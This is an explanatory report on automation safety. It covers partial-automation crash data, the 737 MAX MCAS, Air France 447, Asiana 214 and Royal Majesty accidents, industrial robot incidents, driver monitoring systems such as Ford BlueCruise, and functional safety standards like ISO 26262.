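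When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot inquiry, it reported a reduction in crashes that its data did not support. It said that crashes with airbag deployments had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed its automatic steering. The consultancy Quality Control Systems later obtained the data and found that the mileage before installation was missing for many of the cars. The crashes over those miles were still counted, which made the earlier rate look too high. In the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the rate had risen by 59%. That increase is weak evidence of harm because it covers only a small part of the fleet. Both figures also concern cars that had the function, whether or not it was on.

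Cicchino made a more careful comparison in a 2024 study for IIHS, which the NTSB summarises. Among Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, she compared cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as collision warning, emergency braking and lane-departure warning. She controlled for other influences, including visibility and headlight quality. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. She concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience, unlike emergency braking, which other researchers have found to reduce crashes.

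Comparing cars with and without partial automation over all their driving avoids the main problem with Tesla's figures, because every mile counts whether the system was on or off. But it can hide a modest benefit or harm. If owners use partial automation for 10% of their driving and it prevents a fifth of the crashes they would otherwise have had in those miles, their total falls by about 2%. With 2,500 crashes in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of 5% or 6%.

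The cars in the study are also older than the Fords in the two fatal crashes. Newer systems may recognise more hazards, but drivers may watch them less closely. Cicchino's result therefore does not show whether a car like the Mach-E is safer with or without BlueCruise.

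## What have accidents with aircraft, ships and industrial machines shown?

Investigators of aircraft and ship accidents usually have more evidence than the two seconds of sensor data from the Philadelphia crash, because flight recorders and bridge logs can cover a whole flight or voyage. But the aviation and shipping cases below all involve conventional automation rather than components trained by machine learning.

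The lessons from these accidents about people and institutions apply fairly well to learned components. Crews missed a change of mode, trusted two displays that drew on the same bad data, or faced several alarms at once, and a learned component could put an operator in any of these situations. Makers and regulators can also assume that a person will catch the machine's mistakes, whether its software is learned or conventional.

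The technical remedies carry over less well to AI systems. Investigators could trace each failure to a sensor, a cable or a rule, and engineers could say what to change. A second sensor can expose a false reading from the first. But a neural network can misinterpret a good camera image, and a second copy of the same network would make the same mistake.

### How MCAS worked on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added this software because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

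The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version, which worked as follows:

1. A sensor measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one.
2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser (the small horizontal wing at the tail) to push the nose down.
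3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they had used the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor. MCAS responded to the false reading as Boeing had designed it to. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly reversed the last few.

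Partial corrections are dangerous because the uncorrected movement adds up. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by ten units each time and the pilots reversed only seven, the stabiliser would be fifteen units out of position after five cycles, even though the pilots had responded every time.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not, and rated it "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating meant that the hazard should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. It assumed that pilots would quickly notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column getting heavier, and would at once pull the column back and re-trim. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which includes setting two switches that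 disconnect the trim motor.

The hazard rating determined how much protection the design needed. Under the fail-safe principle in US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, no single failure should cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had rated the hazard "catastrophic", it would have struggled to justify relying on one sensor.

Boeing tested its assumption with pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator tests therefore could not show whether pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement among several alarms.

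FAA guidance allowed Boeing to make this assumption, and the company made it for all its models. Experience also gave it some support, because a different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the trim motor and finished the flight safely, but only after several nose-down movements, and the captain switched the motor back on once before leaving it off. After landing, he reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer. The next crew could not have learned from these that they needed to switch off the trim motor.

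The Ethiopian Airlines crash is harder to attribute to missing information. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual with a description of the symptoms and instructions to use the two switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But by then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed movements consistent with the motor being on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. When the NTSB published its recommendations, it said it had not analysed the pilots' actions, so the recommendations do not establish whether another crew could have saved either aircraft.

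### What pilots and the FAA knew

Before the Lion Air crash, neither the flight manuals nor their training gave pilots any guidance on MCAS. KNKT concluded that this made it harder for them to respond. It also found that Boeing had not properly enabled an alert that should have shown that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* shows that some of this silence was deliberate. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing trim function, because presenting it as new could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing also rejected an MCAS indicator light.

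The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check parts of a new design for compliance on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. This can be sensible, since they know the aircraft best, but they depend on the manufacturer for their jobs. According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not.

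In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. After having pilots evaluate the hazard in the simulator again, it kept the "major" rating. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements group about this change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities, found that the certification documents contained no assessment of MCAS as a complete function. This made it hard for FAA staff to judge MCAS independently.

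Boeing counted on pilots to catch an MCAS failure, pilots counted on Boeing and the FAA to tell them what could fail, and the FAA relied largely on Boeing's analysis. The simulator tests were the main check on whether pilots would react as expected, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing could have made all three changes before the first delivery.

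### Air France 447

An assumption much like Boeing's had already proved wrong in an accident over the Atlantic. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority, BEA, describes the loss of an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected inconsistent measurements, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

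The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in charge. The false readings lasted about a minute at most. The pilots had a procedure for flying without reliable airspeed by controlling pitch and thrust, but neither called for it. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

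The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA suggests several possible reasons. The pilots had little experience of stalls, and two brief warnings at the start may have seemed false. The flight director bars, which disappeared and came back, may also have led the pilots to think their inputs were right.

The warning then became misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

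In this accident, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. Neither co-pilot had trained for manual flying or unreliable airspeed at high altitude, and the pilots received no clear message that the computers had found the airspeed readings inconsistent. This was not over-reliance in the ordinary sense, because the pilots did not leave the flying to a failing system.

Institutions had also relied on the pilots, rating a total loss of airspeed data as "major" in the safety analysis because they expected pilots to diagnose it quickly. The BEA found that this expectation had failed, and warned that a crew that no longer understands a situation may fail at both flying the aircraft and finding the right procedure. Its report had been public for more than three years when Boeing re-evaluated MCAS in 2016.

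### Asiana 214

The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 misunderstood automation that was working as designed. On 6 July 2013 their Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742*, so the pilots were judging their descent by eye.

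The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) explains that the aircraft was too high on its approach when the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Together, these actions put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a set speed, into a "hold" mode, and the pilot did not realise that it had stopped controlling the speed.

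The airspeed display was correct throughout, and the levers were visibly at idle. But at 500 feet the height and speed looked about right, because the aircraft was passing through the correct values for both. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, calls these indications deceptive. The speed kept falling, and by the time the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft could no longer do so.

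The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reports. In its formal finding, the board put the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring first, and listed the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as a contributing factor. A better manual could have explained the "hold" mode in a sentence or two, but the weaknesses of a learned component can rarely be explained so briefly.

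### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The clearest case of over-reliance is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995. The ship, with 1,509 people aboard, was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lists the officers' over-reliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several warning signs.

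About an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading and does not correct for wind and current. It chirped for one second and then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check for that mark, because its designers expected a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions. The receiver could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

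The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. But the GPS unit was now also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass readings, so the two positions agreed while the ship drifted. The drift averaged about half a nautical mile per hour, so both positions would have been wrong by 200 metres after about a quarter of an hour, yet the ship sailed on for more than 33 hours.

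The officers had learned from experience to wait for the alarm. When the satellite signal had dropped out before, the radar map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded. This time, the map looked normal and no alarm sounded.

Loran-C, an older radio navigation system on the bridge, was working and could have shown the error. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and found the two positions about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the ship was by then more than ten miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems. The master checked the ship's progress several times, but he used the chart and radar map, which depended on the same GPS data.

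That evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar when he expected one and took it for the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It probably marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, explaining later that the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket, and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing about either report. Someone had left the depth alarm on its harbour setting of zero. Otherwise it would have sounded, possibly up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

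The autopilot's maker had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that performed faultlessly, and had proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* already automated part of that supervision, and the crew were reassured when it stayed silent.

### Robots and autonomous trucks

Factory and mine accidents often involve a different kind of reliance. The person in danger may be working near the machine rather than supervising it, and expecting it to stop, stay where it is or go another way.

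In 1984 a robot at a die-casting plant in Michigan fatally injured an experienced operator who had entered its working area while it was running. The robot pinned him between its back end and a steel pole. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health investigated, and warned that workers may recognise the danger from the working end of a robot's arm but overlook its other moving parts. The guarding failed to keep the operator away from the moving robot, and he probably misjudged how it would move.

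In 2014, a driverless haul truck at a Western Australian mine turned across the path of a water truck with a driver aboard, and the two collided. The haul truck's sensors detected the water truck, but too late to avoid a collision at the speeds they were travelling. According to the state's mining regulator, however, detection was not the main problem. The water truck's driver had not known which way the haul truck would go, and the regulator also criticised how the mine managed changes to the routes in the control system.

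In South Korea in 2023, a robot that stacked boxes of peppers crushed a man who was inspecting its equipment. Police suspected that a box he was carrying had triggered the robot. If so, its sensor could not distinguish a man carrying a box from a box alone, and the guarding failed to prevent the robot from moving while he was within reach. A police investigator told the Associated Press that the robot was a simple machine without artificial intelligence.

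Investigators did not blame a learned component in any of these three cases, so the cases provide no direct evidence about learned controls in machinery, though they suggest where such controls could create new risks. Suppose a factory replaces the fence around a robot with a camera system that stops the robot when a person approaches, but misses one approach in 10,000. If 50 workers each approach the robot 20 times a day, the system will miss somebody about once every ten days. The robot will not hit someone every time, but workers who have always seen it stop may walk closer and look less carefully.

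### Four questions about each accident

| Accident | What failed | Who could have known | What cue was available | Why nobody acted on it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | One sensor, and a design that trusted it | Boeing, from its own simulator tests | Trim wheel movement and column force | Pilots faced several alarms, and most had never heard of MCAS before the first crash |
| Air France 447 | Airspeed probes, then the crew's response | Airbus, the airline and regulators, from earlier incidents | Stall warning and disagreeing speeds | Surprise, little relevant training and misleading displays |
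| Asiana 214 | The crew's understanding of the autothrottle | Boeing and the airline | Airspeed display and idle thrust levers | The crew expected the autothrottle to hold the speed |
| *Royal Majesty* | Antenna cable and position alarm | The officers, from Loran-C | "DR" on the screen, lights and a missing buoy | The map looked right and the alarm was silent |
| Michigan robot | Guarding and probably expectation | The employer | The robot was visibly moving | The worker probably did not expect danger from its back end |
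| Haul truck | Route planning and expectation | The mine's planners | The route in the control system | The driver did not know the truck's route |
| Korean robot | Perception and guarding | Whoever planned the inspection | The robot could still move | Unclear from the police account |

More attentive operators would probably have prevented the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, because the crew had a day and a half to notice the error and a second navigation system to check against. They might also have prevented the crash of Asiana 214, whose pilots had a correct airspeed reading in front of them. Attention would have helped much less in the 737 MAX crashes, because the pilots were responding to the aircraft's movements throughout. The unchecked reliance in that case was mostly in the safety analysis.

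Records of flights on which the crew coped with a problem can show whether an assumption about pilots is correct before there is a fatal accident. The BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and that nobody had noticed the pattern and corrected it. Lion Air had similar evidence from the flight before its crash. That flight ended safely, but the aircraft made several nose-down movements before the pilots identified a problem that Boeing had assumed they would recognise at once.

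## Can operators be kept attentive by monitoring, design and training?

Carmakers assume that a driver using partial automation is watching the road, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly. But carmakers can check their assumption on every trip with a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive and alerts her if she does not seem to be. The system can keep her eyes on the road more of the time. There is less evidence that she will then react when the automation fails, so researchers have also tried changing the automation and how people learn to use it.

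### What the sensors measure

| Signal | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | Where the driver is looking, and a hand that rests without turning |
| Touch sensor in the wheel | Contact with the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Head pose | Which way the face points | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Gaze | Which way the eyes point | Whether the driver takes in what is there |
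| Phone detection | A phone-like object in the camera image | Every other distraction |

None of these signals measures attention directly. Mueller and colleagues point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A driver who looks straight ahead with a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else would pass every sensor check in the table.

Ford's monitor infers attention only roughly. A camera on the steering column estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. The system treats the driver as attentive only when the zone is the windscreen, so it accepts a blank stare ahead but not a look through the side window at a merging lorry. The NTSB confirmed after the Philadelphia crash that the camera also cannot tell whether the driver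 is looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight.

The monitor is not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness either. Ford has a separate drowsiness feature, but it analyses how the driver steers, so it is no help while BlueCruise is steering.

### From a timer to a safe stop

Drivers need to check mirrors and instruments, so a monitor cannot sound an alarm at every glance away. It usually starts a timer instead. Ford's system, as the NTSB describes it, then works as follows:

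1. After five seconds of looking away, the driver gets a visual warning and a chime. If she is looking at the instrument display, she gets only the visual warning at first, and the chime follows three seconds later.
2. If she still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
3. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines.

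Makers start with gentle alerts because a sudden loud alarm could annoy a driver or startle her into swerving. But in the Tesla trial that Mueller and colleagues analysed, the first, silent stage could last up to 15 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph covers about 470 metres. The last stage was a slowdown with a lock-out.

A slowdown reduces the force of any collision and may rouse a driver who has ignored the alerts. However, it can leave a very slow or stationary car in a motorway lane, the kind of hazard that both Fords failed to avoid. Slowing the car is a reasonable last resort when a driver has fainted, but a poor routine response to distraction.

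### Five seconds in San Antonio

The San Antonio crash shows how much depends on what resets the timer. Ford's monitor set it back to zero whenever it detected the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. The NTSB recovered the driver's glances for the last five seconds before impact:

| Driver looks at | Duration (seconds) | Ford's timer at the end | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
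| Console | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Console | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Console | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 |

The driver looked away for four of the five seconds, but the monitor recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The timer never got past 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the way to an alert. Each glance at the console was also shorter than the two-second maximum recommended in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices.

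Euro NCAP uses a different rule. For a car to earn a top safety rating, its monitor must detect when the driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. None of the driver's last three looks at the road would have reset it, so at impact the count for those five seconds would have been 4.0 seconds rather than zero.

Four seconds is too short to trigger a warning under that rule. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, adding those four seconds to the two longer glances that had set off the earlier alerts, each lasting at least five and possibly eight seconds. This estimate looks too high, because the first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the glance that triggered it must have happened before the 30-second period began. Counting only the part of that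 glance within the period gives a total of 10 to 13 seconds, plus any looking away that the car did not record.

That would still reach Euro NCAP's limit, unless the driver looked at the road for two seconds at some point, which would restart the count. The warning might then have come too late or not at all.

Euro NCAP's three-second limit for a single long glance might have made a clearer difference. With that limit, the alert that came 8 seconds before impact would have come 10 to 13 seconds before, at about the time the Honda came into view. But the driver had looked back at the screen after both of Ford's alerts, and might have done the same after an earlier one.

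### What the ratings and rules require

| | Euro NCAP | IIHS safeguard ratings | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of falling short | No top safety rating | A lower rating | No approval for the system |
| What the system must monitor | Long glances, repeated short glances and phone use | Gaze and hand position, for a "good" rating | The driver's hands and eyes |
| If the driver ignores the warnings | Not part of the glance rules above | The car must slow to a stop, for a "good" rating | Warnings escalate, then the car stops |

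UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", its name for partial automation. It applies in the European Union and other places that use UN vehicle regulations. A separate EU rule has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. These warnings must also work during manual driving. The United States has no equivalent of either rule, and the NTSB has said it urgently needs one.

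IIHS tests driver monitoring, but for a "good" rating a system must also prevent drivers from using the automation above 80 mph or with automatic emergency braking switched off. None of the first 14 systems earned that rating, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). One system, in a Lexus, was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In January 2026 the IIHS list still covered only those 14 systems, so it provides little information about the newest cars.

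BlueCruise was among the 11 systems rated poor, although it scored "good" for attention reminders and "acceptable" for driver monitoring. It and Ford's other system shared the highest monitoring score of any system IIHS had tested, yet BlueCruise's monitor recorded the San Antonio driver as attentive. A high score shows that a system has the features IIHS looks for, but not that it prevents crashes.

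### How much do alerts change behaviour?

The month-long Tesla trial suggests that a single reminder has a modest effect. Mueller and colleagues estimate that drivers had both hands off the wheel 48% of the time in the ten seconds before a silent warning and 35% of the time in the ten seconds after it.

The threat of a lock-out may work better. Lock-outs fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that robust safeguards can make behaviour safer. Two of the four drivers who experienced a lock-out tried to switch Autopilot back on two seconds later, so they evidently noticed the loss. But the drivers had learned to satisfy the steering sensor, which doesn't require watching the road. A gaze-tracking camera checks something closer to what drivers are supposed to do, so those who learn its rules should at least look up more often.

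Drivers might accept stricter rules. Bean (2022) reports an IIHS survey in which a slim majority of Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had experienced lock-outs found them irritating. But most respondents agreed that lock-outs would make them feel safer once they knew their purpose.

Before-and-after evidence on stricter monitoring is poor. In the Volvo trial, IIHS could not attribute the differences between groups to the newer software. Nobody outside Tesla can say whether its cars crashed less often after the 2023 recall, because outsiders don't have the mileage data. A carmaker could get much better evidence by sending stricter monitoring software to half its cars first and comparing the two halves' crashes per automated mile.

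### Looking at the hazard and still hitting it

Even a perfect gaze monitor would leave one problem unsolved, which Victor and colleagues demonstrated on a test track in 2018. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their path, and the automation did not respond.

In one study, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object they were looking at. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and researchers had explained the system's limits to them. Those who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

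The 28% is not a reliable estimate for real roads, because people on a test track may assume that the organisers will not let them hit anything dangerous, and some may have thought a bag was not worth avoiding. But it shows that a driver can pass every check a monitor makes and still fail to act, because she has no reason to think she needs to.

### Designs that keep the operator involved

Designers can change that expectation by letting the driver do part of the work. With shared steering, the automation stays on when the driver makes small corrections. Other systems switch off as soon as she steers, which gives her a reason not to touch the wheel.

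IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes an online survey of 1,260 regular users of Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla systems. Drivers whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey recorded what drivers said they would do rather than how they drove, and the cars also differed in brand, marketing and monitoring.

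The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura that suggests another reason shared steering may help. A system that yields easily to the driver also holds the centre of the lane less precisely, and feeling this discourages the driver from leaving everything to the car. But the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise, a hands-free system, allowed shared steering in both fatal crashes, and neither driver was steering.

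A car can also display how uncertain its automated system is. In 2013 Helldin and colleagues tested this with 59 drivers in a simulated drive through snow. Those who saw a continuous display of the uncertainty trusted the system less and took over faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they relied on the display to signal when to look back. That may be a worthwhile trade-off if the display is accurate, but it gives drivers a second system to over-rely on.

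An uncertainty display can show only the uncertainty that the software has detected. In Philadelphia, the software recorded no vehicle ahead for about a second before the radar picked up the Elantra, so such a display might have shown nothing unusual.

Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the state of the operator or the task. In its simplest form, it hands a task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. People who took over the monitoring task for ten minutes caught significantly more of the automation's later failures than people whose task stayed automated throughout. A car could hand back the driving on a quiet stretch of road, but many owners buy the system so that they don't have to drive there.

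A more ambitious system would respond to each driver's state of mind. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, estimated the trust, perceived risk and workload of 20 people in a driving simulator with Level 3 automation. Their method keeps a range of possible values for each driver and narrows it when the driver reports how she feels or switches the automation on or off. It used these estimates to predict whether a driver would be using the automation up to a minute later, and did so better than two alternative methods.

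A car with such estimates might send earlier takeover requests to a driver who trusts it too much. However, the experiment tested only the estimates. The simulated car never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether acting on the estimates would make anyone safer. Drivers also had to answer questions at junctions, which private owners may not tolerate.

### Practising with failures

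Judging by the five-minute briefings in the Japanese simulator, telling people that a system can fail does little. Letting them experience failures seems to work better. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some encountered wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that the aid might be wrong.

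Verifying each diagnosis required certain readings, and the researchers then counted how many of these each participant looked up. People who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked significantly more, but still not all of them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment was small and short, so it does not show how long the effect lasts. The robot-guide experiment also suggests that seeing one mistake may not be enough when people are under pressure.

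Some employers can repeat the lesson during ordinary work. Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a fictional weapon into the scan of a real bag, which keeps screeners expecting to find something and measures how often they do. A foundry could likewise put castings with known cracks on the line to measure what share its inspector misses. Test hazards would be unsafe on a motorway, so drivers would need a simulator or a test track, and private owners rarely have access to either.

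Airlines have simulators and can require pilots to train in them. In 2013 the FAA urged US airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Since 2019 US airline pilots have also had to train for stalls and for the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which the Air France 447 co-pilots had never practised handling at high altitude. These measures are sensible responses to known gaps, but more hand-flying alone would not maintain navigation skills, which had faded most among the 747 pilots.

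### Should anyone have to supervise?

IIHS and the NTSB both want stricter monitoring, and they have a fair case. People already use partial automation, gaze-tracking cameras are in production, and the Euro NCAP rules would close two of the gaps that the BlueCruise crashes exposed. The NTSB has asked Ford to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and to detect whether drivers are looking at the road or at something between them and the road.

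Others conclude that people are unsuited to supervising automation. In 2013, Google's driverless-car project, which became Waymo, filmed employees using a motorway system they were supposed to supervise. Some used phones, put on make-up or napped. According to its later chief executive, John Krafcik, this persuaded the company to abandon supervised driving and build cars that need no driver. This account comes from a company that sells the alternative, but it is consistent with the independent trials.

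The NTSB accepts much of this argument. In its report, it describes people as "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks" and considers design that keeps drivers engaged a stronger approach than instructions and warnings. The disagreement is mainly about how much a monitoring system can compensate for this human limitation.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a system that failed once per 10,000 miles improved on its less reliable predecessor only if the driver missed fewer than 10% of its failures. If drivers who were watching the road missed 28% of them, as on the test track, one failure per 36,000 miles would go unhandled, compared with one per 100,000 for the predecessor. Real failures may be easier to handle than the one on the track, but no published trial shows that a monitor reduces the share drivers miss to below 10%.

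Skipping the supervised stage is also difficult. Level 3 still requires a driver who can take over on request, and makers of Level 4 cars need to collect evidence of reliability over many millions of miles. Until they have that evidence, people would keep driving themselves, helped by crash-avoidance systems such as emergency braking.

A middle course is to allow supervised automation only where a lapse is less likely to be fatal. The NTSB has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds according to what the whole system can do. If a car's emergency braking can reliably avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, a 62 mph limit on hands-free driving would protect people even when the driver is not watching. Such a limit seems safer than relying on better driver monitoring alone, because it does not depend on changing what the driver expects. It would make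 partial automation less convenient, but Cicchino's study found no reduction in crashes from partial automation that would be lost.

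## What do safety standards ask of a learned controller?

A 62 mph limit on hands-free driving protects people only if the car's emergency braking works at that speed. Safety standards describe the work that should support a claim that it does. Most of these standards belong to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards from malfunctioning control systems. Its main methods are older than learned components and fit them poorly.

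### From hazard to target

Functional safety work follows much the same order in every industry. Engineers identify the hazards, rate them, set a target for the function that guards against each one, design to that target and verify the result.

In the hypothetical factory that replaced a robot's fence with a camera system, the hazard is that the arm hits a worker. Under ISO 13849, the machinery standard, engineers rate this hazard by whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of escape lead to the strictest target, performance level e. If workers could usually get clear, the target is level d. Engineers often meet level d with two separate stopping circuits that check each other. They then calculate the failure rate from data on the parts and test the stop.

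IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic control systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead. For functions that work continuously or often, the two scales line up as follows:

| Fewer than one dangerous failure in | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | – | a |
| 100,000 hours | SIL 1 | b |
| 330,000 hours | SIL 1 | c |
| 1 million hours | SIL 2 | d |
| 10 million hours | SIL 3 | e |
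| 100 million hours | SIL 4 | – |

For a protection system that is needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits failures per demand, from one in 10 at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

The factory's camera missed one approach in 10,000, or one every ten days. If the factory runs day and night, that is one miss per 240 hours, over 4,000 times the limit for level d. The maker could still correctly report level d, because the calculation counts failures of parts such as relays and processors. It does not count misses by a working camera whose network fails to recognise a worker. Separate standards cover how well a sensor detects people.

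Aviation authorities start from the worst effect a failure could have:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average rate | Development level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | D |
| Major | Much less safety margin, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

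The last column gives the development assurance level, which sets how strictly engineers must develop and check the software. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it wrongly guessed how pilots would react. That rating made the tolerable rate 10,000 times higher and weakened every later step.

### Why ISO 26262 has no failure rate for software

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates a hazard by its severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in the situation (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (1 to 3). The standard assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from a table, but adding the three scores gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

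ASIL D sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours for electronic hardware, but no such target for software. A cracked solder joint affects one car at a time, and makers can estimate how often joints crack by ageing many of them. A software fault, however, is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Littlewood and Strigini showed that nobody can measure such rare failures before sale.

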